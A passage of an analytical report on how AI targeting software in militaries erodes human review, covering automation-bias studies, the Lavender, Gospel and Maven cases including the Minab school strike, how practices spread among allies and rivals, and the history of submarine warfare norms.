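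The skill that comes with experience may decline if people rely on AI for long enough. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors who regularly used AI to find growths in the bowel did without it. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures. After they began using it, they did so in 22.4 per cent.

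This was an observational study, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that no established remedy existed. Colonoscopy is also a manual and visual skill, unlike judging intelligence about a house. The study did not measure skill loss among target reviewers, though it makes such loss plausible.

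People can also pick up a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers removed it, and extended them to ambiguous cases. An officer who has spent a year with software that mistakes busy houses for command posts might make the same mistake when an enemy jams the network and the software is unavailable. The officer needs independent judgement even while the software is working, because catching its mistakes takes much the same skill as finding targets without it.

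### What training, workload limits and interfaces can do

A simple warning seems to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that warnings reduced how far people took on the AI's bias. One of its experiments told some participants how often the AI was wrong, told others how often it was right, and gave a control group no information about its accuracy. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. A reviewer who is told that one proposal in ten is wrong, and then sees 200 that look good, may stop believing the warning within days.

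The case for longer training rests mainly on the West Point comparison and on the better performance of experienced radiologists. Both compare existing groups, and neither comes from an experiment in which only some people were given a course. The nine-country study also gives a reason to be careful with short courses. If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little about it, an hour's introduction could make a sceptical novice too trusting. This is a guess based on a survey taken at one point in time, but an armed force could easily test it by running an exercise with planted errors before and after the course.

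The evidence for workload limits is more indirect. Participants in the nine-country study switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter times with more obscured pictures, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Bode cites earlier research finding that automation bias increases under pressure and stress. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) examined an aid that highlights possible underwater threats. The aid did not improve detection when participants were alert, and their detection with it did not get worse when they were tired. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. This is a good reason to limit shifts, since a second check is most useful when the reviewer has doubts and asks for one. None of these studies tested a cap on the number of targets per officer.

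Researchers often recommend that people decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face matching task* (2026) found that performance fell steeply when AI predictions were wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The measure is sensible but clearly not sufficient, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants also decided first, and most still changed their answers when the robot contradicted them. Deciding first probably helps most when people have good grounds for their answer, which requires access to the original data and time to look at it.

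The order in which a computer lists results also affects how people examine them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an earlier test with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive possible matches ranked by a computer. Researchers secretly shuffled the results, and the examiners still spent more time on the print at the top. Targeting software that ranks its proposals could direct attention in the same way, even if the ranking is poor. On-screen explanations are an uncertain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best designs prompt people to verify an output independently, while simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

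### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages in these experiments are not estimates of how often officers approve wrong targets. The researchers made errors common in order to study them. Real software may be wrong much less often, which would make its errors harder to notice. Real reviewers may also have colleagues, lawyers and several sources to consult, and they know that somebody may die. The face-matching study suggests that participants may agree with an AI too readily because a wrong answer has no consequences for them. The higher stakes of combat could make people more careful, although fear and exhaustion could easily have the opposite effect.

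Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to other settings than its absolute figures. Unearned trust misled both students and experienced radiologists, so it very likely affects intelligence officers too. The size of that effect is unknown, and more surveys of cadets will not establish it. The most useful study would plant known errors in a long exercise for serving officers who already use AI software, working at their usual pace and with their usual team.

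Even a large effect on individuals would not amount to a change in a norm, because officers can slip into approving targets within seconds and still believe that a proper check takes five minutes. A norm could also change without changing individual judgement. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed them might approve every target despite serious doubts about each one.

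Individual habits start to affect a norm when other people plan around them. If most officers clear a target in 36 seconds, a commander may come to expect each reviewer to clear 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift. A newcomer who spends five minutes on each target will finish only 120 and have to explain why the other 880 are still waiting for review.

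## How targeting routines change what counts as a human decision

A commander with 880 targets waiting for review can find more reviewers, cut the list or shorten the check. If the commander shortens the check, later officers will learn the short version as the unit's normal practice, whatever they privately think a proper review involves. This can happen without anyone changing a written rule. The change can also begin well before anyone approves a target, because colleagues who worked on the target earlier have already settled much of what the reviewer can decide.

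### From collection to assessment

Armed forces call the steps leading to a strike the "targeting cycle" or, informally, the "kill chain". The steps vary between militaries, and staff may compress them into minutes when a target is moving. The table shows a typical sequence for the marked house.

| Step | What people decide | What software can do | What later officers may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
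| Collection | Which streets, phones and vehicles to watch | Sort drone video and intercepts | Whatever nobody watched |
| Identification | What the house is | Label it a probable command post | Evidence that pointed the other way |
| Nomination | Whether it goes on the target list | Rank it against other targets | Houses just below the cut-off |
| Legal and collateral review | Whether an attack would be lawful, and how it would harm civilians | Estimate who is inside and draft a legal justification | How uncertain the estimate is |
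| Approval | Whether to attack, wait or reject the target | Recommend a weapon and a unit | Options the software ranked lower |
| Strike | Whether anything has changed since approval | Send coordinates to the crew | Changes since the last picture |
| Assessment | What the strike hit and whom it harmed | Compare pictures and propose new targets | Victims under the rubble |

Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of decision support, with different problems. But the first affects the second, because a label attached during identification becomes the reason for nomination.

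Suppose software scores houses from 0 to 100 for how closely they resemble known command posts, and a staff officer has it nominate every house above 80. That produces 500 targets, of which 50 are wrong. When the unit runs short of targets, the officer lowers the cut-off to 70, which adds another 500 houses, 200 of them wrong. If reviewers catch one mistake in ten, they let through 225 wrong targets instead of 45, even though they are no less careful than before. The most important decision was lowering the cut-off, and the officer may have made it without looking at any of the houses.

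Commanders can also settle part of the legal review in advance. Lawyers must assess proportionality, which means judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Some armed forces set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. Software can easily apply such a number. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that decision support may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, adds that this could normalise civilian harm. Officers may come to treat any strike below the number as acceptable, even though the number only determines who must make the judgement.

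*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) compares an officer who relies on an AI agent's selection of data to a prosecutor who charges a suspect because the police left out an alibi backed by video. It concludes that reasoning over such a selection is not human judgement in any substantive sense. That conclusion goes too far, since human analysts have always selected what commanders see. A better test is whether the officer could have found what the agent left out, which requires access to the original data, time to look at it and some reason to suspect an omission.

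### How organisations loosen their own rules

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an American officer who became a management scholar, described one way that checks disappear. In April 1994 two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots expected to be the first to enter the no-fly zone that day, so they did not expect friendly aircraft there. But the helicopter crews had got used to going in before them, and were on a different radio frequency. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way units gradually adapt written procedures to local needs. Each adaptation works well until one unit depends on another to follow the original rule.

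If the rules require two sources before a house can be targeted, an intelligence team short of time might start counting a second report from the same software as the second source. The lawyers might then see two sources listed and stop asking where they came from, and each team would think the other had checked.

Normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is when an organisation comes to see departures from a safety norm as normal because they have caused no visible disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells her main case, the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights. Each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove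 that it was unsafe. The managers who approved Challenger's final launch sincerely believed it was safe.

Targeting staff get even weaker feedback than the shuttle engineers did, because a wrong strike can look like a success. Suppose that one in 50 quick approvals leads to a wrong strike and the unit hears about only one wrong strike in ten. After 100 quick approvals, the unit has probably made about two such mistakes, but there is about an 82 per cent chance (0.998^100) that it has heard of none. Most units in this position would know that quick approvals had saved time but not that any had led to a wrong strike.

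Barkett and colleagues list four conditions that encourage normalisation: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, the secrecy that results from dividing work between departments, and weak independent oversight. They argue that all four exist in the companies that build the most advanced AI, which largely define, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations. Their paper is conceptual, and they measured nothing inside those companies. Their historical cases are all disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

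The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. An officer who approved the house in 36 seconds could easily end up in this position. The approval carries the officer's name but not the names of the people who set the cut-off and planned the shift. Blaming the officer also protects the routine, because the commander can replace the officer and keep the same workload. Some officers really are careless, and an inquiry can check for this by asking whether a careful officer with the same time and information would have caught the mistake.

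### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations of quick approval concern two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to journalists, Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged Gospel and described it as a way to produce targets quickly for analysts to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that a targeting system had generated 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, where the military had once produced 50 a year. These statements show that the number of proposed targets rose enormously, but not how well anyone reviewed them.

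The claims about review come mainly from an April 2024 article on Lavender by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. Another said they attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. The officers also described preset allowances of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant.

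If this account is correct, the sample check was the most careful human judgement in the process. A 10 per cent error rate in a sample of 300 names is a reasonable estimate of the rate across the whole list, with a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, but it does not identify which of the remaining names are wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been marked wrongly, and checking that the target was male would correct only the cases in which the software had marked a woman. Being on the list did not necessarily lead to an attack, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

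The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also maintains that AI is used only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that legal advisers and others review the results later.

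That last point is a weaker defence than it appears, because software used at an early stage can determine what later reviewers consider. The requirement for independent examination answers the allegation much more directly, provided that officers followed it. Abraham's sources say that they often did not. Neither the accounts of six people nor a written procedure can show how often officers across a large military complied. Records of how long each approval took, what the officer opened and how many names officers rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

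### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

American officials have said much more in public about the Maven Smart System. Palantir now makes the system, which grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google left after the 2018 staff protest. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack it, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). During the war that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days by the White House's count, or about 340 a day.

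Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This assurance does not specify how much time or information those people will have.

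The software's supporters claim that it saves a great deal of labour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a much larger saving in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed in *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. That would be at least a 1,300-fold rise in output per person, which is hard to believe unless the two weeks exclude most of the intelligence work. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had been compiling the list of Iranian targets for decades. Much of the judgement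 behind a quick plan was therefore years old.

One of the old entries was wrong. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described the attack as an American mistake. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack amounted to a war crime.

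The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays earlier reporting.

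Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed the people who compiled the target list and thought AI might have caught the mistake by comparing satellite images or simply searching the internet. Investigation officials later told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

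These accounts are compatible, because people made the original mistake long before the war and Maven may have affected how hard anyone looked for it. The officials said that preparing target lists had taken minutes, when it used to take hours, while the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. But they spoke anonymously about an unpublished report, so the claim of over-reliance remains an allegation. Critics also cite a finding that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) repeats these figures, which date from 2024. They concern recognising objects in images and would not explain an attack on a fixed site already on a list.

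The officials' account resembles practical drift in that staff expected the software to perform a check that its maker says was never part of its function. But drift is a departure from written procedure, and the most relevant checks were optional. One was target vetting, in which staff confirm the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether vetting took place. There is also no public evidence of normalised deviance, which would mean that staff had skipped such checks before and been reassured when no bad news followed.

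It is also too early to say who will take the blame. The claim that "humans" were at fault points towards intelligence analysts, at least one of whom had recorded the changes at the school.

Faster preparation does not have to reduce deliberation, since a commander can spend the hours saved on closer review. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that analysts, lawyers and commanders still check targets before a strike. They may well do so, but if they all trust the same outdated entry, several reviewers offer little more protection than one.

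### Making careful review routine

Careful review can become routine too. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded Pentagon teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of targets and developed less dangerous ways to attack them. Their review was never mandatory, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had become usual. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut staff across several of these teams by about 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, shrank from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but the case shows that a voluntary routine can disappear quickly when an organisation removes the people who perform it.

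Some professionals still object to the change, which is one sign that a norm of careful review survives. Wes Bryant, who used to work on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told ProPublica that the United States was departing from established rules and norms and that there was "zero accountability".

A second review helps most when it is independent. If a list contains 100 wrong targets and each of two reviewers independently catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, 16 get through. If the second reviewer sees the same screen and assumes the first has already checked the targets, close to 40 could get through. At Minab, an independent reviewer would have needed a source other than the targeting database, such as the school's own website. Bode (2026) likewise recommends that users cross-check a system's output against other data, partly to keep their own skills from declining.

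Software can do some of this checking. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But some staff expected Maven to do this checking even before they had good reason to. Now that they have a better reason, they may check even less themselves.

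A pause can last until a condition is met instead of for a fixed time. For example, a target on an old list might go forward only after someone compares a current image with the one on file. An image of the Minab site from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Staff could have made this comparison in any of the years before the war without delaying a strike. The rule would be harder to follow for moving targets, but they are less likely to have seven-year-old entries.

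Logs make it possible to find out whether staff carry out such checks. In February 2024 an American strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An official said that Maven had helped to choose targets in that night's 85 strikes, but the military later said it could not tell whether it had used AI in that strike, according to the Latvian news site Press.lv's *Проект Maven*. A useful log would record what the software proposed, which evidence the officer opened and why the officer accepted or rejected the proposal.

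Without such records, outsiders must rely on crude comparisons. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. According to a second-hand summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 over two years, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, though deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia earlier in 2017. The figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they are not enough to conclude that it increased harm.

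An after-action inquiry can turn one failure into a change in procedure if commanders and instructors act on what it finds. The inquiry into Minab has been slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off a review of the intelligence behind the attack. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for the main findings in July. By late September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it.

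## How practices spread from one military to another

Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for Maven by the end of November 2026. Polish officers will get much the same software as their American counterparts, but they may not get the lessons of the Minab strike. A military that copies another's equipment does not automatically copy its procedures or its idea of what a competent officer does, and Bode's theory depends on that idea spreading.

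Ways of using AI travel through four main channels.

| Channel | What militaries copy most easily | The belief that may come with it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported equipment | Hardware, default settings and target criteria | The operator needs to do only what the maker planned | The buyer changes the settings or forbids a mode |
| Shared alliance systems and standards | Software, data formats and some procedures | A good ally works at the alliance's pace | Members attach conditions to their data or distrust the supplier |
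| Imitation of what seems to work in war | A device or tactic | Armies that do not copy it will lose | It fails, the next enemy is different, or something else works better |
| Common training and doctrine | Procedures | Competent officers work the way the instructors do | National schools teach something else |

### Exported equipment

Air defence systems have spread furthest. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states operate them, and many of those states bought a design from abroad. The French Crotale, for example, automates every decision in detecting and tracking a target, and gives the operator a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor. A country that buys the Crotale also gets this division of work between operator and software, even if its own officers would have designed it differently.

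Weapons can also be sold with target criteria already set. A maker with many customers has good reason to write these as broadly as the Patriot criteria that covered the British jet in 2003, even though each customer may face only a few of the missiles the criteria are meant to cover. The buyer can narrow the criteria if the contract allows it and someone on its staff knows how.

Bode concludes that states did not intend to create a norm of reduced human control. Exports help explain how one could develop anyway, because a state can reduce the human role by importing equipment, without ever discussing the change. So the fact that 89 states own the equipment is very weak evidence of what they think an operator should do.

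### Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Heavy jamming in the war in Ukraine has disrupted the link between drones and their operators. The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching its video. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, and it works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the operator. One response is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a vehicle while the picture is still clear and software on the drone follows the vehicle for the rest of the flight.

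As a hypothetical example, if jammers cut off 70 of every 100 drones before impact, at most 30 can hit. Software that completes half of the interrupted attacks would raise that maximum to 65. A commander could adopt the software for that reason alone, without any view on human control.

With this kind of guidance, a person still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack once the link fails. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. The phrase "AI drone" can also refer to a drone whose software searches for a new target after losing the first one. This reduces human control much more, because the operator has then chosen only the area.

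It is hard to say how common either kind is. The press reports Bode cites about Ukrainian loitering munitions do not show how often either occurs. The Turkish news site Anews, reporting on UN talks in November 2026, notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. A reliable estimate would need recordings from a sample of attacks that show when the operator's last command reached the drone.

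Russia's response is also poorly documented. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) report that observers saw minimal Russian use of AI and autonomous features early in the invasion, despite the government's earlier claims that it was becoming a leader in military AI. In September 2022 the defence ministry announced a department for AI development, whose head claimed that almost all of Russia's "high-precision" weapons already included AI. Bode and colleagues doubted this, partly because of the war's economic cost. Their evidence stops in early 2023, so it doesn't show what Russia's drones can do now.

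Both armies have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot block. The cable limits where the drone can fly, but the operator keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Armies can therefore respond to jamming without giving up human control, although they have also found at least one remedy that reduces the operator's role.

Officers elsewhere have drawn their own lessons from the war in Ukraine. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke is chief of AI in NATO's Task Force Maven, which runs the alliance's version of the software. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, he says that soldiers in hostile countries now have experience of "autonomous warfare" and that NATO has to close the gap by sharing data. He compares the war to the First World War, when armies had new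 weapons but had not learned to combine them. He wants machines to communicate directly, so that "the human can only get involved when they have to", but he also wants people to keep enough agency to change the course of a losing fight.

This belief is about the proper human role, so it is better evidence of an emerging norm than any purchase. But it is one officer's opinion, given in an interview. Another officer could conclude from the same war that NATO mainly needs more cable, more jammers or more operators. Armies imitate someone's interpretation of a war, and the interpretation they adopt may depend on which systems they have already bought.

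### How NATO adopted Maven

As in the earlier threshold example, existing use of Maven was an argument for NATO to adopt it. American commands around the world were already using the software heavily when NATO chose it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, told the defence publisher Janes that it was "active and proven" in nine member countries.

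NATO bought an AI-enabled warfighting system without considering a competing supplier. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's communications agency, NCIA, says that the purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements to the final agreement on 25 March 2025. NCIA calls this one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history and lists targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses.

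Training followed within months. In August 2025 more than 100 people took a Maven course, with one version for general users and another for developers, at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs the alliance's largest exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) says that Palantir's developers also helped to prepare scenarios for Steadfast Duel, the first exercise to train NATO's three joint force commands (Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk) at the same time. Officers from many countries can learn a procedure built into such an exercise and then take it back to their own militaries.

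Training is the most likely of the four channels to spread a norm, but the public statements about this course mostly praise speed. Colonel Arnel David, the task force's director, promised that NATO would be "better and faster". Readers cannot tell from such statements whether an officer gains or loses points for stopping to question the software.

NATO declared the Maven Smart System fully operational in technical terms on 22 June 2026 and cleared it for classified networks, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It now has more than 10,000 users, served by a team of eight under two American officers. Some commanders were still working out what the system could do while NATO installed it. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley told Janes. The first users' habits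 can easily become everyone's procedure when there is no established one.

NATO has clearly adopted the software and is teaching shared ways to use it. There is no public evidence that it has also adopted the American pace of approving targets. Member countries keep their own rules for their own weapons, and the task force says NATO owns its data and controls every update.

Some members are resisting Maven, but mainly because it is American. Germany left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar platform, France is developing its own, called Arcadia, and the Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. A person familiar with the German plans said the remaining options could within a year do about 80 per cent of what was needed. Poland was more receptive to Maven, which its soldiers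 had already tried in exercises with American forces, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*.

A military that rejects a supplier may still adopt the practice. The German company Helsing presented a rival program, Clarity, in November 2026. It uses hundreds of AI agents to study satellite images, drone video and written reports, then identifies possible targets and prepares data for weapons. Helsing says that a person approves each target, according to Infobae's *Alemania excluyó a Palantir, empresa estadounidense de software, de la lista* (2026). Advertising this suggests that the company expects European buyers to want human approval, but it does not show how long those buyers expect approval to take.

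### China, Russia and the United States

Allies share software and courses, but rivals mostly do not, so similar conduct among rivals needs another explanation. Bode, Huelss and colleagues compared China, Russia and the United States using position papers, defence policies and their own observation of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. These sources are good evidence of what governments want others to believe and which rules they resist, but much weaker evidence of what their crews do.

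China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its 2018 definition covers only weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, attack regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that can be switched off would therefore fall outside the ban. China is also developing loitering munitions that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that Chinese delegates still insist that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control.

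Russia opposes any new rules and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. It has called autonomous weapons a speculative matter for the future, but has also cited experience with existing systems as proof of their benefits. The United States wrote one of the first national policies on autonomy in weapons. The policy requires "appropriate" human judgement, and the United States describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. US delegates argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

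Bode and colleagues find that all three governments are sceptical of binding rules, though to different degrees and for different reasons, and are trying to keep room for their own weapons programmes. They warn that a norm of diminished human control could spread silently as the weapons spread. But the comparison shows only that each government wants to decide for itself how much control is enough, not that the three agree on the amount.

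### A shared norm or similar pressures

Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to accept limits to rivalry, military advantage and the wish to preserve their status. Those motives could lead three governments to act the same way without any shared idea of what is proper. Anthropologists face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem, in telling whether two societies with the same custom borrowed it from each other or developed it separately.

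The two explanations are hard to separate in the history of the three states, because each side's practice was both an example and a threat to the other. Many Chinese analysts watched the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and the later drone campaigns, and concluded that the United States led in military AI and robotics. American planners then cited Chinese and Russian modernisation as a reason to invest in the same technologies.

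Comparing militaries with different experiences would help show whether jamming or contact with Ukraine leads them to adopt terminal guidance. Some face heavy jamming but have had little contact with Ukraine's army or its suppliers, while others train with Ukrainians but expect little jamming. If only the first group adopted terminal guidance, jamming would be the better explanation. If the second group adopted it too, contact would seem to matter. Researchers would still have to find out whether officers in either group thought the practice right or merely useful.

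In the three-state comparison, the best evidence that a government approves of existing practice comes from the United States, whose delegates presented the Phalanx and Aegis as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. Bode's theory needs this kind of evidence, in which a government publicly calls an existing practice proper. Russia's appeal to existing systems is weaker evidence because it mostly concerns effectiveness. China's public insistence on human control is evidence against such approval, at least officially.

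Similar pressures therefore explain most of what these three rivals have in common. A shared norm is more plausible inside NATO, where officers use the same system, attend the same courses and can criticise one another's work. But nobody has published evidence that these officers criticise colleagues for being slow.

### How restraint spreads

Careful practices can also spread through the same channels. NATO members can attach conditions to the intelligence they share, and Lubecke described how Maven enforces one of them. If a country labels an image "not for targeting", the software can prevent users from all 32 members from using it in any targeting work, so nobody has to remember the restriction.

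This limit is real but crude, because it controls which data officers may use and not how carefully they think. It could even do harm if the hidden image were the one showing a school where the database lists a barracks. A better label would stop officers from using the image to propose a target but still let them use it to reject one.

Allies could also set conditions on joint operations. A country might provide refuelling aircraft only for strikes that two people had checked against separate sources. This would influence the other allies if they needed the aircraft. But if five allies could each carry out a strike and only one insisted on a second source, the headquarters could give the job to one of the other four. The strict ally would keep to its own standard without changing anyone else's. Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, said of interoperability that "we always fight in alliances".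 Fighting in alliances gives a government that wants slower approval a chance to influence its allies, but also puts it under pressure to give way.

### Armed groups

Before the UN conference of November 2026, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly gain access to autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibited these weapons.

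Armed groups can buy or capture drones and imitate tactics they see in videos from a war. Software that follows a marked vehicle could spread this way because it needs only a camera and a small computer. A system like Maven is much harder to copy because it depends on satellites, secure networks and a large staff. Most armed groups also don't belong to the alliances or attend the staff colleges through which militaries share procedures. They may therefore acquire the weapon without the legal review, the conditions set by allies or the training in when to hold fire, unless a government that sponsors them supplies those as well.

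## What happened to norms around earlier military technologies

Armed forces have not used AI-based targeting for long enough to show what their current practices will lead to. The record for older technologies varies widely. Submarine commanders abandoned a written rule within weeks of going to war. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the states that own such weapons have never agreed to ban their use. The record is more mixed for norms on drone strikes, landmines and civilian casualties.

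### Submarines and the London Protocol

By tradition, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop and search it, and could sink it only after moving its passengers and crew to safety. In the First World War German submarines sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), many of them without warning. The London Protocol of 1936 repeated a 1930 treaty rule that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. It made exceptions only for merchant ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near enough for the weather at the time.

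A submarine could hardly obey this rule against a ship that fought back. To obey, it had to surface, where gunfire could sink it, and it had no room for passengers. The drafters also left "merchant ship" undefined. According to Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, an Italian delegate had asked for a definition at a conference in 1921–22, and the American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it.

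Germany and the United States both abandoned the Protocol's limits soon after entering the Second World War. From 1938, British captains had instructions on when they could fire on submarines, and in October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had told them to ram U-boats if possible. Germany had copied the Protocol into the rules it gave its submarine commanders, but by 17 October, less than seven weeks into the war, it had ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. American advisers had predicted at the earlier conference that the public would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare, but no administration fell after the US Navy ordered it against Japan on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

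Mallison and Mallison defend most of these sinkings. They argue that merchant ships which carried guns, sailed in convoys or reported submarines by radio had joined the naval war and lost their protection. They cite the lawyers behind the rule, who wrote in 1930 that it did not cover a merchant vessel "at the moment participating in hostilities". That wording fits a ship ramming a submarine much better than it fits a ship carrying wheat. If helping a country's war economy is enough to lose protection, the Protocol protected almost nobody in a war of that kind.

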